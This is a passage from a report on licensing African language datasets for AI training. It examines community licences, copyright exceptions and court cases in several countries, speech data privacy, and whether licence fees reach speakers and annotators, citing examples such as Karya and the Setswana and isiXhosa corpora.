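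The critics have the better case on the benefit terms, which are vague. Tarkowski, who is broadly sympathetic, writes that NOODL does not make its tiers fully clear and that people need more examples of how benefit sharing would work. A company lawyer looking at DhoNam would find no price, no minimum contribution and no way to tell whether the company had done enough. Careful companies would probably use other data, and careless ones would give nothing. Other data is easy to find for Dholuo. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo speech under CC0, compared with 51 hours in DhoNam, though volunteers had checked only 30 of the 120.

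Supporters see some of this friction as useful. A user who has to ask what the community wants must at least speak to someone in it, whereas a CC BY user may never know who the speakers were. It also makes sense to let communities ask for different things, as some may need computers and others a dictionary. But a provider can keep that freedom and still publish default terms, such as a fixed fee for companies and a copy of the results from universities. Okorie and Omino themselves recommend standard exchange conditions, which would do more for NOODL than further redrafting of the legal text.

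They also accept that each new licence makes choosing harder. Okorie found in a workshop exercise that many people in African language research already use open licences without fully understanding them. NOODL adds another option, and Esethu varies it by defining the favoured group differently. Users also have to learn the new terms, and a developer combining fifty datasets may drop the two with unfamiliar licences. Okorie and Omino propose guides and tools for checking compatibility. Tarkowski suggests that large platforms such as Hugging Face could explain the licences side by side. Either would help, but someone has to pay for it and keep it up to date.

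### Adoption so far

In April 2026, Tarkowski described NOODL as one licence applied to one dataset. That dataset, DhoNam, has 26,091 clips from 59 adult speakers. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence in Kenya released it in December 2025, after workshops in which community representatives chose the licence. The Setswana corpus followed in May 2026, bringing NOODL to two documented datasets in two languages. Rajab and colleagues present one dataset under Esethu.

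These numbers are very small compared with the field. GIZ's *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025), a survey for the German development agency, covers 180 African datasets, most of which had open licences.

The three adopters also have close ties to the licences. CIPIT advised the Dholuo community on the choice, Marivate is an author of both the Setswana corpus and NOODL, and Lelapa AI wrote the licence for its own recordings. This is normal for a new licence, but it means nobody has yet shown that a group without a licence expert at hand would choose and manage one of these licences.

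Funders' rules may be one reason for the slow start. Marivate's small Setswana corpus is under NOODL, but his much larger Swivuriso dataset, funded by the Gates Foundation and Meta, is under CC BY. Funders often insist on permissive terms, as Okorie complains in Tarkowski's report. Until they change their rules, the new licences will probably be used mostly for small datasets with flexible funding.

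Much of the published writing on these licences comes from people with a stake in them. Okorie and Omino's article acknowledges funding from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta. The Mozilla Foundation also commissioned Tarkowski's report with support from GIZ, and both organisations paid for the DhoNam recordings. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) summarises a June 2025 panel on African language data that a Mozilla employee chaired. Mozilla has an interest in NOODL's success because the platform it founded hosts the first dataset under the licence. Meta has the opposite interest because the licence would make it pay. Tarkowski's criticisms of the China gap and the vague benefits are more credible because his funder had little reason to want them.

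## Whether licence terms bind companies that train AI models

A copyright licence restricts only people who need permission, so a company can ignore any of the conditions described so far, including the benefit NOODL requires, wherever the law already lets it copy a dataset for training. The same term can therefore bind a company that copies the data in Johannesburg but not one that copies it in Singapore.

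### Creative Commons' guidance on AI training

In September 2026, Creative Commons warned that a stricter licence may not prevent AI use, a point that goes back to a legal primer, *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025). It now tells people who want no AI use at all that the only way to guarantee this is not to share the work, which also keeps it from researchers, teachers and archivists.

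Under Creative Commons' two-step approach, a developer first asks whether it needs permission, both to copy the dataset and for any passages the model may have memorised. If it does, the NC term restricts more than the share-alike term. A company that trains a paid service on an NC corpus breaks the licence as soon as it copies the files, while a company that trains one on a share-alike corpus may never break the licence.

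Many people read a Creative Commons label as permission to train AI models, and Creative Commons accepts that the broad permissions in its licences explain why. It had proposed standard preference signals that creators would attach to their work and developers would follow voluntarily. The communities it consulted replied that signals without enforcement do not shift power. By April 2026 Creative Commons had come to agree and had begun work on other tools.

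### Exceptions in different countries

| Law | Who may copy for training without permission | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, research exception | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | Very little; a contract cannot take the exception away |
| EU, general exception | Anyone with lawful access, including companies | Opt out in machine-readable form, or forbid it by contract |
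| Japan | Anyone whose purpose is not to enjoy the work itself | Show that the copying unreasonably harms its interests |
| Singapore | Anyone with lawful access | Control access; contract terms against analysis are void |
| United States | Anyone whose copying a court finds to be fair use | Sue, and argue that it is not fair |
| India | Nobody clearly, beyond private use and research | Sue or negotiate |
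| Nigeria | Non-commercial researchers, and perhaps others | Sue or negotiate |
| South Africa | People using written works, but not sound recordings, for research or private study | Sue or negotiate |

Courts have begun to test the EU rules. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes huge lists of captioned image links for AI training, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke to check it against its caption. The agency that displayed the photograph banned automated downloading in its terms of use. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the appeal court rejected Kneschke's claim in December 2025 because LAION, as a non-commercial research association, could rely on the research exception. The court also held that the general exception applied because the ban, written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021,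 according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The case has gone to the Federal Court of Justice.

Other courts have read the opt-out rule differently, though not in cases about AI training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* reports that an Amsterdam court in 2024 required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process, while a Danish court in October 2025 accepted a ban in a publicly accessible web policy.

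The EU's highest court has yet to rule on training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on the case on 3 November 2026. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, but said the general exception ordinarily permits it if developers have lawful access and respect opt-outs, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar rules out using pirate sites or evading technical barriers. He accepts robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may collect, as an opt-out, and would also accept a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. The court often follows an Advocate General's advice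 but is not bound by it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

An NC label is probably not an opt-out by itself, because the licence does not affect copyright exceptions. A provider who wants to keep companies from training on a dataset should add a separate, machine-readable reservation. This would be pointless with CC BY, which already lets companies train. The usual tool, robots.txt, works poorly for datasets. The website's owner controls the file, so a group that hosts its corpus on Hugging Face cannot edit it, and copies of the dataset do not include it. A reservation in the dataset's metadata would stay with copies, though a developer could dispute whether its crawler was able to read it.

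Japan's copyright exception, in force since 2019, covers commercial training, and copyright owners cannot opt out. It does not cover copying that unreasonably harms the copyright owner, and Japan's culture agency gives the example of copying a database that its maker sells for data analysis. A provider that offers a paid licence, as GhanaNLP does, might therefore have a claim in Japan that a provider of free data would not. Developers have more freedom under Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act, which permits copying for computational analysis, commercial or not, and voids contract terms that would prevent it.

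American courts decide fair use case by case, looking mainly at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. By July 2025, two lower courts had accepted the defence for AI training (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The judge in the Anthropic case held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In the Meta case, the writers who sued lost largely because they had too little evidence of harm to their sales, and the judge warned that other developers might well lose. Earlier that year, a Delaware court had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which used a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing search tool.

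India has no copyright exception for data mining, only fair dealing for purposes such as private use and research. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in exchange for royalties paid to a central body. Under this proposal, a non-commercial term would not stop a company from training on a dataset, but the provider would have a claim to payment, which is much of the purpose of dual licensing.

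Nigeria's 2022 Copyright Act gives non-commercial research as one example of fair dealing. A company could argue that commercial training is also fair dealing, although the word "non-commercial" weakens that argument. South Africa's 1978 Copyright Act does not extend fair dealing for research to sound recordings so, as the Act is written, even a university needs permission to copy a speech corpus.

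A licence thus binds developers most firmly in some of the countries where the speakers live. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that countries with restrictive data mining rules forfeit AI models that understand their own languages. Meta paid for the work, but Masakhane's loss of JW300 fits the argument. Biga accepts that easier access to training data reduces the direct benefits to its owners. A data mining exception would let a Nairobi group use a publisher's translations without asking, but it would also let a foreign company use the group's corpus in the same way.

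### An isiXhosa corpus in three countries

Suppose a university in the Eastern Cape records ten hours of isiXhosa speech, owns the recordings and posts them on an open website under CC BY-NC. A firm copies them to its servers, trains a paid transcription service and never republishes a recording. What the university can claim depends mostly on the law where the firm makes its copies.

If the firm copies in the United States, the university can sue for infringement and the firm will plead fair use. The rulings on books help the firm less than they seem to, because people write books to be read, while a speech corpus exists to train models. The firm's purpose is therefore the same as the university's. Both California judges also refused to count the loss of fees for training licences as harm, but a training licence is the main thing the university has to sell. These differences put the case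 closer to Ross and give the university a serious argument, though it cannot count on winning.

If the firm copies the dataset in Germany, the result probably depends on whether the university has validly opted out of text and data mining. If it has not, the general exception for text and data mining would cover the firm, since open posting gives it lawful access. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* counts content freely available online as lawfully accessible. If the university has validly opted out, the exception does not apply and the firm needs permission, which CC BY-NC does not give for a paid service. The university could then ask a court to stop the copying and award what a licence would have cost.

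Even without an opt-out, a dataset's owner might argue that licensing a speech corpus for training is its normal exploitation, which EU law does not allow an exception to conflict with. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that this test does not change the result for training in general. A dataset made for training is a harder case than a news article, though. The EU's separate database right protects only makers based in the EU or in countries with a special agreement, so it would not help an owner based elsewhere.

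In Singapore, the university has almost no claim, because the exception covers commercial training, an opt-out has no effect, and a contract term against analysis would be void. The university could act if the firm passed the recordings to others for unrelated purposes, or if it got them by breaking through an access barrier.

A company with offices in all three places can choose where to copy the recordings. Selling the finished service in Germany would infringe German copyright only if the model or its output contained protectable parts of the recordings, which is unlikely in a system that turns speech into text.

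### Whether share-alike reaches model weights

The share-alike duty depends on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. Two rulings from November 2025 differed on whether a model can hold copies. In a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA, a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The judges treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, which the mining exception did not cover. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* notes that critics accused the court of taking a short cut to liability. In London, the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures.

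Both rulings make memorisation important, so share-alike would most plausibly reach a model that can reproduce its training data. A translation model trained on a few thousand Ewe sentences might repeat some of them word for word. A speech-recognition model is unlikely to reproduce a recording, because it outputs text. Creative Commons points out that, for now, a provider can find memorised material only by prompting the model and looking for close matches.

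Even if share-alike terms applied to model weights, a company could avoid them by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access. Free-software developers faced the same problem when companies ran modified programs as online services without distributing them. Tarkowski recounts that they responded with a new licence, the Affero GPL, which requires such companies to offer users the source code. Dataset providers could write a similar duty into a licence, but it would not bind a company wherever the company did not need a licence to train.

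### What contracts add

In the EU, a provider may use a contract to prohibit commercial training that the general exception would otherwise allow. If the Eastern Cape university made users accept such a contract before downloading, the German firm would breach it by training a commercial model, even if the firm had never seen a machine-readable opt-out.

American courts have limited when a website's terms bind companies that copy its data. In 2024 a federal judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not apply to a company that collected public pages without logging in. Another judge held that the social network X could not use its terms to control copying of posts that belonged to its users, because federal copyright law already governs such copying. Under the second ruling's reasoning, dataset hosts, and providers who own little of the text in their corpora, may be unable to control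 copying through their own terms.

Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), disputes between Mozilla and users go to arbitration, and users must cover Mozilla's costs if they have a dispute with a provider. Providers must enforce their own licences and get no such protection. They may also recover very little, because contract damages usually compensate for a loss, and a provider who gave the data away has lost little money. Stating a price for unlicensed commercial use in the licence would help them recover more, although courts in many countries reduce sums they consider punitive.

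No contract binds someone who finds a copy of the dataset on another site, so the provider must rely on copyright, and the question becomes whether the finder had lawful access. EU law gives no clear answer for a leaked corpus on an ordinary download page, because the page is not an obvious pirate library but the owner did not choose to publish the corpus there. Singapore's exception can protect a finder who does not know that the copy infringes. A provider who discovers such a user should therefore write to them at once, so that they cannot claim ignorance for any later copying.

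### Recorded voices as personal data

Data-protection law usually covers speech corpora, whoever owns the copyright, because a voice can identify someone even after the provider has removed the name. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act lets speakers withdraw consent and limits sending their information abroad without consent or comparable protection. A South African provider should therefore ask speakers specifically about unrestricted public download before posting their recordings that way.

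The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies established in the EU, wherever the speakers live. In the isiXhosa example, a speaker in the Eastern Cape could ask the German firm whether it holds her recordings, demand that it erase them and complain to a German regulator free of charge. She could do this even if the firm had a perfect copyright defence, and it is more realistic than a copyright suit for someone without a lawyer.

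The firm could point out that withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful. It may also rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, in which case the speaker has to object and the firm may try to justify continuing to use the data. Or it may argue that it cannot identify anyone from unnamed clips. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that coded data can fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind it. That ruling may not help much with voices, because a voice can be matched to other recordings of the same person.

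European data-protection authorities said jointly in December 2024 that they would judge case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data, and that they could order a company to delete a model it had developed unlawfully. Such an order seems unlikely if the dispute concerns only ten hours of speech out of the thousands used for training.

Speakers have weaker legal protection elsewhere. The United States has no general federal privacy law, though some states protect biometric data such as voiceprints. Singapore requires consent for many uses of personal data but exempts publicly available information, and a firm could argue that this exemption covers an openly posted corpus.

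### Finding out that a model used the data

A provider cannot use any of these rights if it does not know that a company trained on its corpus. Like Company had this problem. Szpunar found nothing to show that the company's articles had been used to train Gemini, and this was one of his reasons for calling the training questions hypothetical.

Dataset providers mostly learn who has used their data from what developers publish. Meta's paper on Omnilingual ASR named about twenty public datasets, but use by a company that publishes nothing is much harder to detect. Researchers can test statistically whether a model was trained on certain recordings, but such tests are often unreliable for a small dataset inside a huge one. A provider could also plant a few invented words or unusual spellings in the transcripts and check whether a model reproduces them, as mapmakers once drew false streets to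 expose copiers. These marks have to be rare enough not to spoil the data, which also makes a model less likely to learn them.

Lawmakers added two duties to the EU's AI Act late in the negotiations, according to the European Copyright Society (2025). Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content and keep a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Szpunar suggests that rights holders use the summaries to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce both duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can also take a model off the European market. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that these penalties do not apply to an organisation like LAION, which makes datasets rather than models.

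The duties are a poor fit for small speech corpora. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow to be general-purpose, so a company that trains one need not publish a summary of its training data. For the models that are covered, the Commission's template asks developers to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as audio, and to describe smaller datasets only in general terms. If a general-purpose model were trained on as much public audio as Meta's largest speech encoder, about 4.3 million hours, a dataset would need about 129,000 hours to pass the threshold, more than three times the size of Common Voice version 24.

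The copyright policy may matter more. It applies to developers outside Europe that offer general-purpose models there, and under the Act's preamble they should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train. An article in ERCIM News, a European research magazine, suggests that this could make Creative Commons' preference signals binding worldwide. That is optimistic, because lawyers disagree about how much legal force the preamble has. But a machine-readable opt-out is easy to add, and the Eastern Cape university could cite it if a developer copied the corpus in Singapore and sold a general-purpose model in Germany. The university would have to persuade the Commission to act, since the Act gives copyright owners no claim of their own and the Commission does not check training data work by work.

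### The cost of a claim

Okorie and Omino list weak enforcement and the difficulty of proving damages among the faults of standard open licences. American figures support their criticism. A copyright case that goes to trial typically costs each side several hundred thousand dollars in legal fees. A winner who registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time can claim a fixed award without proving a loss, but the maximum is $150,000 per work, and a compilation counts as one work. The university's corpus would probably be one compilation, so the award might not cover its legal fees unless the court also ordered the firm to pay them. Without timely registration, the university would have to prove its loss or the firm's profit from ten hours of speech. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, at roughly $3,000 a book, covered only books registered in time.

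German courts are cheaper for small claims, and the loser pays much of the winner's costs. They can also set damages at a reasonable licence fee, which is easier to work out if the provider publishes a price. A provider who finds its corpus republished without permission can often avoid court by asking the host to remove it, but this does not work against a trained model.

The best-known lawsuit over open licences and AI training concerns software. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California in 2022, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit its licences require. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let the claim for breach of the licences continue. In 2024 the case went to an appeal court on a different point, the removal of copyright notices, with the licence question still undecided. The photographers, publishers and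 music societies who brought the other cases were not enforcing an open or community licence on a dataset, so those cases are weak evidence of how a judge would treat one.

Licence terms still influence some developers who might win in court, such as the People's Speech team, which was cautious about non-commercial recordings. Sarah Pearson, a lawyer at Creative Commons, has suggested that because copyright's reach is uncertain, some users have reason to accept conditions in return for clear permission. That reason is strongest for a company with a legal department, a reputation and customers in many countries, and much weaker for a firm that trains quietly in Singapore.

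## Whether benefits reach speakers and annotators

A company can obey a dataset's licence, and even pay for the data, without any money reaching the speakers and annotators. Speakers and annotators can benefit in six ways, and the terms of release affect some of these benefits far more than others.

| How a contributor gains | Terms that can affect it |
|---|---|
| Pay for the work | None directly, because the provider pays before release |
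| A share of later fees | Any terms that let the provider charge, such as paid access, NOODL, or a non-commercial licence with paid exemptions |
| New paid work funded by fees | Esethu, which requires it |
| Equipment or training | NOODL, or any terms that make users negotiate |
| Credit | Every licence except CC0, though the credit usually goes to the provider |
| Better technology in the language | All of them, and permissive terms let in the most developers |

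A project can pay speakers and annotators under any licence. The Pretoria team paid the Swivuriso speakers and still released their recordings under CC BY, while Common Voice releases recordings from unpaid volunteers under CC0. The licence can affect pay indirectly, though, because a funder that wants open data may offer wages only to projects that agree to open terms.

### The labour in the Setswana corpus

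Three students each labelled the 3,565 Setswana tweets, for a total of 10,695 labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues used the software's timestamps to measure the gap between one label and the next. The median gap fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The whole job would take about 59 hours at 20 seconds a label and about 27 hours at 9 seconds, or 9 to 20 hours for each student.

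The students certainly worked longer than that. A median does not reflect the extra time spent on tweets that took someone five minutes. The estimate also leaves out reading the guidelines, discussing disagreements between two training rounds, and settling the final labels. It does not include the time of the researchers or the people who wrote the tweets.

Abdulmumin and colleagues do not give the hourly rate. At $10 an hour, probably generous for a student assistant in Pretoria, the labels would have cost between $270 and $590. If a company then paid $1,000 for the corpus and the provider passed all of it on to the students, they would get more from that one sale than from the labelling. But they got their wages before anyone had downloaded the corpus, and the sale may never happen.

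### Karya's wages and royalties

The best evidence on how much resale adds to wages comes from Karya, an Indian non-profit that hires people on low incomes to record speech and do other data work for companies, foundations and governments. When TIME visited two villages in Karnataka in 2023, a teacher, Chandrika, had earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading Kannada aloud, roughly what she made in a month at her school after paying for the bus. Karya would add a 50% bonus once it had checked the recordings. A health charity had commissioned them for an app about tuberculosis. Karya also planned to sell them to other buyers and give all the resale money to the speakers in proportion to their hours.

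By then Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people, or about $27 each. It had also distributed $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people, or $29 each. The average royalty was about the same as the average worker's wages, although the people who received royalties were probably early recruits who had also worked more than average. The other 26,000 had received nothing from resales, and TIME met nobody who had received royalties.

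Karya does not seem to have published a royalty total since. Its *End of the Year Report* (2024) and *End of The Year 2025* (2025) give the number of workers and tasks but no royalties. The 2025 report puts total wages at $3.2 million and the number of people who had joined at 134,565. That is an average of about $24 each, slightly less than in 2023, though some of those people may not have started work. Two academics, writing in Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, describe the royalty payments as thin and say that companies prefer to buy data outright.

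In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chopra, Karya's chief executive, says that if a company pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers costs. If a second company buys the same dataset for the same price, the workers get all of it, so one resale pays them a third more than the first sale. By the same formula, the Setswana labels would sell for between $360 and $790, and a single resale would more than double the students' pay. The number of buyers affects workers' income much more than the exact share of each fee.

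The languages with the least data have the fewest buyers. Chopra says companies will pay for data in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, while work in tribal languages depends on philanthropy. Karya makes the tribal-language datasets open, so nobody has a reason to buy them and they earn no royalties. About 48,000 people, more than a third of everyone who had joined Karya by January 2026, recorded speech for Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya built with Google. It will also be open, so their wages are probably all the money they will get from it.

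Karya says on its website that workers earn royalties whenever someone uses their data. Chopra describes a narrower arrangement in which workers earn royalties when their data is resold, so a company that bought one licence and trained ten models would pay only once.

Royalties also move risk onto the contributor. Chandrika had $2.25 in her bank account before she started, and someone in that position would reasonably prefer a higher wage today to a share of sales that may not come. Chopra says a buyer would pay about ten times the ordinary price for exclusive use of a dataset. That could mean much better pay up front, but it would lock out everyone else, including researchers working on the same language.

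The argument for a continuing share is that nobody knows at the start what a recording will be worth. EM Lewis-Jong of the Mozilla Data Collective gave Cullen the example of a student who sells an unlimited clone of their voice for a few hundred pounds, while the platform that bought it rents voices to businesses on six- and seven-figure contracts. A right to part of the resale price protects people in the rare case where the data becomes very valuable. For ordinary datasets, a better hourly rate probably helps them more.

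### Esethu's projected growth

Esethu offers more paid work instead of a share of the fees. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested licence fees could expand their isiXhosa corpus from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% each quarter.

These assumptions do not produce 893 hours. Monthly revenue would be 1% of the original cost in the first quarter, then 1.2%, 1.44% and about 1.73% in the next three, which adds up to 16.1% over the year. If the original cost covered the first 10 hours, 16.1% of it would pay for another 1.6 hours. The eight original speakers recorded an average of 1.25 hours each, so the fees would pay for roughly one more speaker, compared with 700 in the projection.

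Rajab and colleagues call their model recursive, so revenue may be meant to rise as the dataset grows. At the stated rates this makes almost no difference, and the corpus would end the year at 11.7 hours. To reach 893 hours, it would have to grow by about 45% every month, or new recordings would have to cost around one five-hundredth as much per hour as the first ones. Growth of 20% per month, rather than per quarter, gives 89 hours, a tenth of the published figure, so a calculation error is possible. They also call the increase "approximately 50fold", although 10 to 893 is 89-fold, and they do not show their working.

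On the stated assumptions, the fees would take almost three years to pay for a second ten hours, even with paying customers from the first month. Shikwambane (2025) promotes the scheme in *A Global First*, on Lelapa AI's blog, but does not mention any fees received.

Selling isiXhosa speech data has also become harder. Rajab and colleagues counted about 61 hours of publicly available isiXhosa speech when they wrote their paper, and Swivuriso has since added at least 250 hours under CC BY. A company that can use 250 hours for free has little reason to sign a contract and pay for ten hours, unless it needs something specific to those ten.

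### Who receives the fee

Esethu's contract reserves every fee for new datasets, so the eight people who read the magazine aloud have no claim on the money. They benefit if the partner hires them again, or if the new datasets lead to something they can use. The contract extracts set no minimum share for speakers, so the partner could spend most of the money on other parts of making datasets, such as managers, software and checking, and still comply. A minimum like Karya's 75% would be easy to add.

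It also matters which speakers get the new work, and a licence that sends fees back to "the community" does not determine this. The isiXhosa team recruited partly through existing networks of recording and transcription contractors. All eight speakers had some education after school, and seven used a laptop for at least some of their recordings. When Karya opened an early version of its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now hands out access codes through local charities, which know who needs the money most.

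CIPIT says that royalties or other benefits under NOODL go to the African dataset owners. For speech, the owner is normally whoever made the recording, so a foreign company's payment for DhoNam would go first to the institution that recorded it, and a payment for the Setswana corpus would go first to the Pretoria group or its university. NOODL requires the foreign user to pay, but the published summaries include no requirement that the recipient pass the money on to speakers or annotators.

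Supporters of NOODL have proposed the African dataset creation split sheet to deal with this. The idea comes from music, where songwriters sign a sheet listing everyone who helped write a song and each person's percentage. The IPKat (2024), an intellectual property blog, explains how people who build a dataset together could do the same, with each community deciding how to acknowledge contributions and, where appropriate, pay for them. CIPIT's project page offers the sheet alongside NOODL but does not report any completed sheets.

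For the Setswana corpus, a sheet might give each student 20% of any payment and the researchers 40% between them. The best time to agree on the percentages is before any money arrives, when nobody has much reason to fight over them. The people who wrote the tweets would get nothing, because the researchers removed their usernames. The sheet only records shares, so anyone who wants to enforce one needs a contract that obliges the provider to pay.

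Split sheets suit small groups. A $1,000 fee divided equally among DhoNam's 59 speakers comes to about $17 each. Among WAXAL's 5,021 speakers, it comes to 20 cents each, less than it would cost to send. Above a few dozen contributors, it makes more sense to spend the money on something shared, as Esethu does, or to pay people properly when the data is collected.

Speakers are not party to sales on the Mozilla Data Collective either, so Lewis-Jong's statement that communities keep 100% of what they charge is true only if the community is the provider. If the provider is a university or a data company, speakers get whatever they agreed with it, which may be only their original wage.

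Sometimes an organisation is the right recipient. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) follows Tattle, an Indian group that builds datasets on online safety and seeks contributors with direct experience of the problem. In one case Tattle paid the contributors' organisations for their partnership. Its contributors have included academics, journalists, social workers and psychologists, and many said they took part to influence how people tackle online abuse. Someone who contributes during salaried hours has already been paid for that time. But paying an organisation would suit a village storyteller badly, and the study notes that such variety among contributors makes a standard pay scale hard to write.

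### Payments on record

| Money after the first wage | Amount on record | People who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Karya royalties up to mid-2023 | $116,000 | About 4,000 |
| Karya royalties since | No published figure | Unknown |
| Paid datasets on the Mozilla Data Collective | None documented | None documented |
| Esethu fees | None documented | None documented |
| NOODL royalties or other benefits | None documented | None documented |
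| GhanaNLP's paid licences | None documented | None documented |

Mozilla's paid datasets are very new. The launch notices from Pangeanic and in Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* do not mention a sale, and neither does Lewis-Jong's September interview. Mozilla Foundation said in May that thousands of laboratories, journalists, researchers and technology companies were already using the platform's datasets. They were using them for free, which shows demand for the data but gives little indication of whether they would pay.

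NOODL has had longer to produce benefits. Tarkowski argues that people should not judge the licence by how many users it has, because it matters as a new idea about openness. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but the 59 people who recorded DhoNam benefit only if a user in a rich country offers something, and no published account describes one who has.

The wider market for AI data gives little reason to expect licence fees to reach speakers and annotators automatically. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly reported deals, mostly for news, images, academic writing and user posts. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who created the material, and only one of those gives an amount, $2,500. The fifteen deals that disclose a price but no revenue sharing total at least $677.3 million. Reddit took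 in $203 million from data licences up to early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Most deals keep their financial terms secret, so some creators may be receiving unreported payments, but a company with a royalty scheme that worked well would have reason to advertise it.

### Training, credit and useful tools

Contributors can gain without receiving a fee. In 2024 Karya trained more than 3,000 people in professional transcription, which pays better than reading sentences aloud. It also reports that its high wages and flexible hours tripled the number of women who took up jobs in a randomised trial with J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty. None of these benefits depended on a licence. Karya runs the training because it needs skilled workers, and philanthropic grants help pay for it.

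A licence such as NOODL could help here, since a small provider may find non-monetary help easier to collect than money. A foreign university might arrange an internship faster than it could approve a payment to Kisumu, and an internship does not have to be divided 59 ways. Choosing who gets it would still require an agreed rule.

Credit depends more on the provider's habits than on the licence. The Setswana paper has eight authors, three of them from the university's Department of African Languages. These three may well be the student annotators, in which case they gained a publication for their CVs that CC BY would not have given them. Masakhane's paper on its news dataset has 65 authors. For speech, credit conflicts with privacy, since the same platforms that require users to credit the dataset also forbid them to identify the speakers. Naming people was safe and welcome when Karya collected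 more than 1,000 recipes in local dialects of eastern and north-eastern India. It paid the contributors and credited them by name, and some of the recipes appeared in a printed book.

Better technology is the benefit that could reach the most people, including those who never contributed. With the tuberculosis app, for example, an illiterate person could ask a private question in their own dialect and get an answer. Other datasets are less clearly useful to speakers. A classifier that sorts Setswana tweets into positive and negative is mainly useful for monitoring opinion, and Abdulmumin and colleagues warn that people could use it for surveillance of Setswana speakers. The people whose tweets made up the corpus could end up worse off.

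### What a small dataset can charge for

The Setswana tests show that a small provider has little leverage over a large AI company. GPT-5 scored 62.2 with six labelled tweets, two of each kind, while the best small model trained on the corpus scored 53.6. The six tweets raised GPT-5's score by 5.4 points, and the three students took between three and six minutes in all to label them. A company could ask any Setswana speaker to write six examples instead of licensing the corpus.

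These results are less decisive than they look. The test set had only about 345 tweets, and the group ran GPT-5 once with fixed prompts. Google's Gemini 3 scored 57.1 without the examples and 57.2 with them. In plain accuracy, GPT-5 without examples scored 57.6% and the best small model 56.7%, and GPT-5 costs much more to run. The corpus is therefore useful as training data for someone who needs a cheap model that works offline or keeps messages private, such as a start-up in Gaborone. Under NOODL, that start-up owes no royalty, and the companies that would owe one need the labels least.

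Newer models would most likely score higher than GPT-5 on this corpus, which would weaken the provider's position further, but there seem to be no published results. The balance will differ in other languages and tasks, and one small benchmark cannot determine it in general.

Selling testing is more promising than selling training data. Nobody would know GPT-5's score in Setswana without the students' labels, and a company that wants to offer a Setswana product needs that kind of check, however good its model is. The 345 test tweets have about 1,035 labels, which represent three to six hours of work at the measured speeds. Once a provider publishes a test set, anyone can use it, and developers may train on it by accident or on purpose. A provider that wants to charge for testing should keep the answers private and score other people's systems itself.

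Buyers of a test also need to trust the labels. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with the students' deadlines and tests, and the last one took a month. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators finish each batch within 48 hours or label together online. Providers would probably have a better product to sell if they scheduled paid sessions around the students' exams.

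Speech providers are in a stronger position. Whisper needed hours of local recordings to improve much in African languages. Recordings of natural conversation, older speakers or medical vocabulary are hard to get any other way. But free data in the same language limits the price of any speech corpus, and the isiXhosa recordings face this problem.

Karya's growth suggests that AI companies pay more readily for new work than for licences to existing data. Its wages rose almost sevenfold in 2025, when it had projects with Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Demand was shifting towards conversation, transcription and evaluation. Karya paid participants in one project, Samiksha, which collected more than 20,000 real questions from Indian users to test language models in eleven languages. A company that commissions such work has to pay before the data exists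 and cannot copy it from elsewhere, so speakers have the most bargaining power at that stage. The money reaches them as wages, whatever licence the provider later chooses.

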